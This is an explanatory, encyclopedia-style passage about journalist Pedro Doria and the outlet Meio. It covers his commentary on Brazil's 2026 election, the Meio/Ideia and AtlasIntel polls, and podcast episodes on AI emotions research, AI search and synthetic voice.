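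A month later Doria published a column titled "Essa Eleição Vai Ser um Inferno" ("This election is going to be hell"). According to Canal Meio's summary, it criticised both camps. The PT wanted the votes of the centre but had just published a manifesto that blamed liberals for the country's problems, and the right was promising an amnesty for people who had tried to stage a coup. (In September 2025 the Supreme Court had convicted Jair Bolsonaro of leading that attempt, which followed his defeat in 2022.) The summary also said there was no liberal candidate to vote for. Because the wording is the company's, it is a better guide to the column's targets than to Doria's reasoning.

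The claim that no liberal was running depends on what counts as a liberal. Romeu Zema, another candidate, had governed Minas Gerais for Novo, a party that campaigns for free markets. He qualifies if liberalism is mainly about economics, but if it also requires a firm defence of democratic institutions, the answer depends partly on his position on the amnesty.

Meio also wrote that the PT's manifesto was factually wrong, and that figures from the World Bank and the FAO, the UN food agency, proved the opposite. Those bodies are best known for their statistics on poverty and hunger, so the dispute was probably about whether liberal policies have made poor people worse off. If so, the figures could refute a claim that poverty had risen, but could not show that liberal policies had reduced it. China accounts for much of the global fall in extreme poverty, and its government combined market reforms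 with heavy state control.

The React edition of 24 April covered taxation and free speech, two traditional liberal concerns. Doria and Restum discussed the cost of the Brazilian state and compared taxes under the republic with those under the monarchy, which ended in 1889. Doria also answered questions about a step the federal government's legal office had taken at the request of Erika Hilton, a left-wing member of Congress. Meio described the step as an attempt to silence politicians, comedians and journalists who had criticised a bill against misogyny on social media.

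On 1 May, after discussing the Senate's rejection of Jorge Messias, Lula's nominee for the Supreme Court, Doria responded to some viewers who wanted "liberal self-criticism" from him. The demand was reasonable to make of Brazilian liberals in general, since many of them had backed Jair Bolsonaro in 2018, largely because his economic adviser, Paulo Guedes, promised free-market reforms. It is harder to justify in Doria's case, because his newsletter, Meio, had criticised Bolsonaro before that year's run-off.

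He also gets abuse from the opposite direction. One anonymous review reproduced by Rephonic insults him as a PT supporter without making a real argument.

### The Meio/Ideia polls

Meio also published election polls with Ideia, a Brazilian polling company. Brazilian media companies have long been involved in polling; Grupo Folha, which publishes Folha de S.Paulo, owns the polling institute Datafolha. Other outlets summarised the findings of Meio's polls, whereas Meio had begun as a newsletter summarising other outlets' reporting.

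The partners were polling on the presidential race by July 2026, when Ribeiro (2026) covered their results for the newspaper Gazeta do Povo in *Meio/Ideia divulga nova pesquisa para presidente*. They published another poll on 30 September, four days before the first round. Brasil de Fato's *Pesquisa Meio/Ideia mostra disputa acirrada com empate técnico* (2026) reported a technical tie between Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro in both the first round and a run-off, meaning the gap between them was too small, given the margin of error, to show who was ahead.

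Flávio Bolsonaro had looked much weaker in May. The poll discussed on Central Meio, which AtlasIntel conducted for Bloomberg, was the first since the release of conversations between him and Daniel Vorcaro, the owner of Banco Master, a bank that Brazil's central bank had closed the previous November. Meio (2026) gave these figures for a run-off:

| | Previous poll | 20 May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
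| Lula | 47.5% | 48.9% | +1.4 |
| Flávio Bolsonaro | 47.8% | 41.8% | −6.0 |
| Blank, spoiled or undecided | 4.7% | 9.3% | +4.6 |

Lula gained much less than his opponent lost. Most of the change was an increase in people who chose neither man, and these voters can return to their candidate more easily than those who have switched sides. The September tie is consistent with that, although AtlasIntel and Ideia are different pollsters and their results are not directly comparable.

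On 21 October, four days before the run-off, a new Meio/Ideia poll covered supporters of the candidates eliminated in the first round, including Caiado, Zema, the self-help author Augusto Cury and Renan Santos. *Nova pesquisa Meio/Ideia mostra para onde vão os votos*, an article in the magazine Veja, reported that most of these voters now preferred Flávio Bolsonaro (Barbosa, 2026). Bolsonaro's gain depended on how many of them there were. If they made up 15 per cent of the electorate and split 60 to 40 in his favour, for example, he would gain three points on Lula.

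### Artificial intelligence

On 6 April 2026, Doria used his weekly CBN column, Vida Digital ("Digital life"), to discuss research by Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. CBN's *IA tem emoções?* ("Does AI have emotions?", 2026) describes the research as a study that maps emotions in AI models. Such a map cannot answer the question in the episode's title. Researchers may find a pattern inside a model that corresponds to fear and affects what the model writes, but this does not establish that the model feels afraid.

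He and Rónai took up more practical questions in the 7 July episode of Pedro+Cora, discussing Chamath Palihapitiya, a Canadian investor who is very optimistic about AI, and the technology's effects on markets, productivity and society. Canal Meio advertised the episode as a test of the pessimistic view against "real data" on innovation, which suggests some sympathy for the optimists. But it ended the advertisement by asking viewers which side they were on, without giving either presenter's answer.

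Two days later they discussed whether AI tools were replacing Google. They compared the answers each gives and talked about how websites try to appear in them. The subject matters to a company like Meio because a search engine sends readers to a publisher's site, whereas someone who gets a full answer from an AI tool may never visit it. Meio's email list gives it some protection, as it does against changes at Facebook. Its curation is more exposed, because a reader can now ask an AI model to summarise the morning's news.

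The 14 July programme was about voice. By then, ChatGPT could speak with human-sounding rhythm, pauses and accents, and the presenters asked what this revealed about Brazilian accents and what accent AI itself has. They then discussed audiobooks and translation, markets where synthetic speech and machine-written text compete with people's work.
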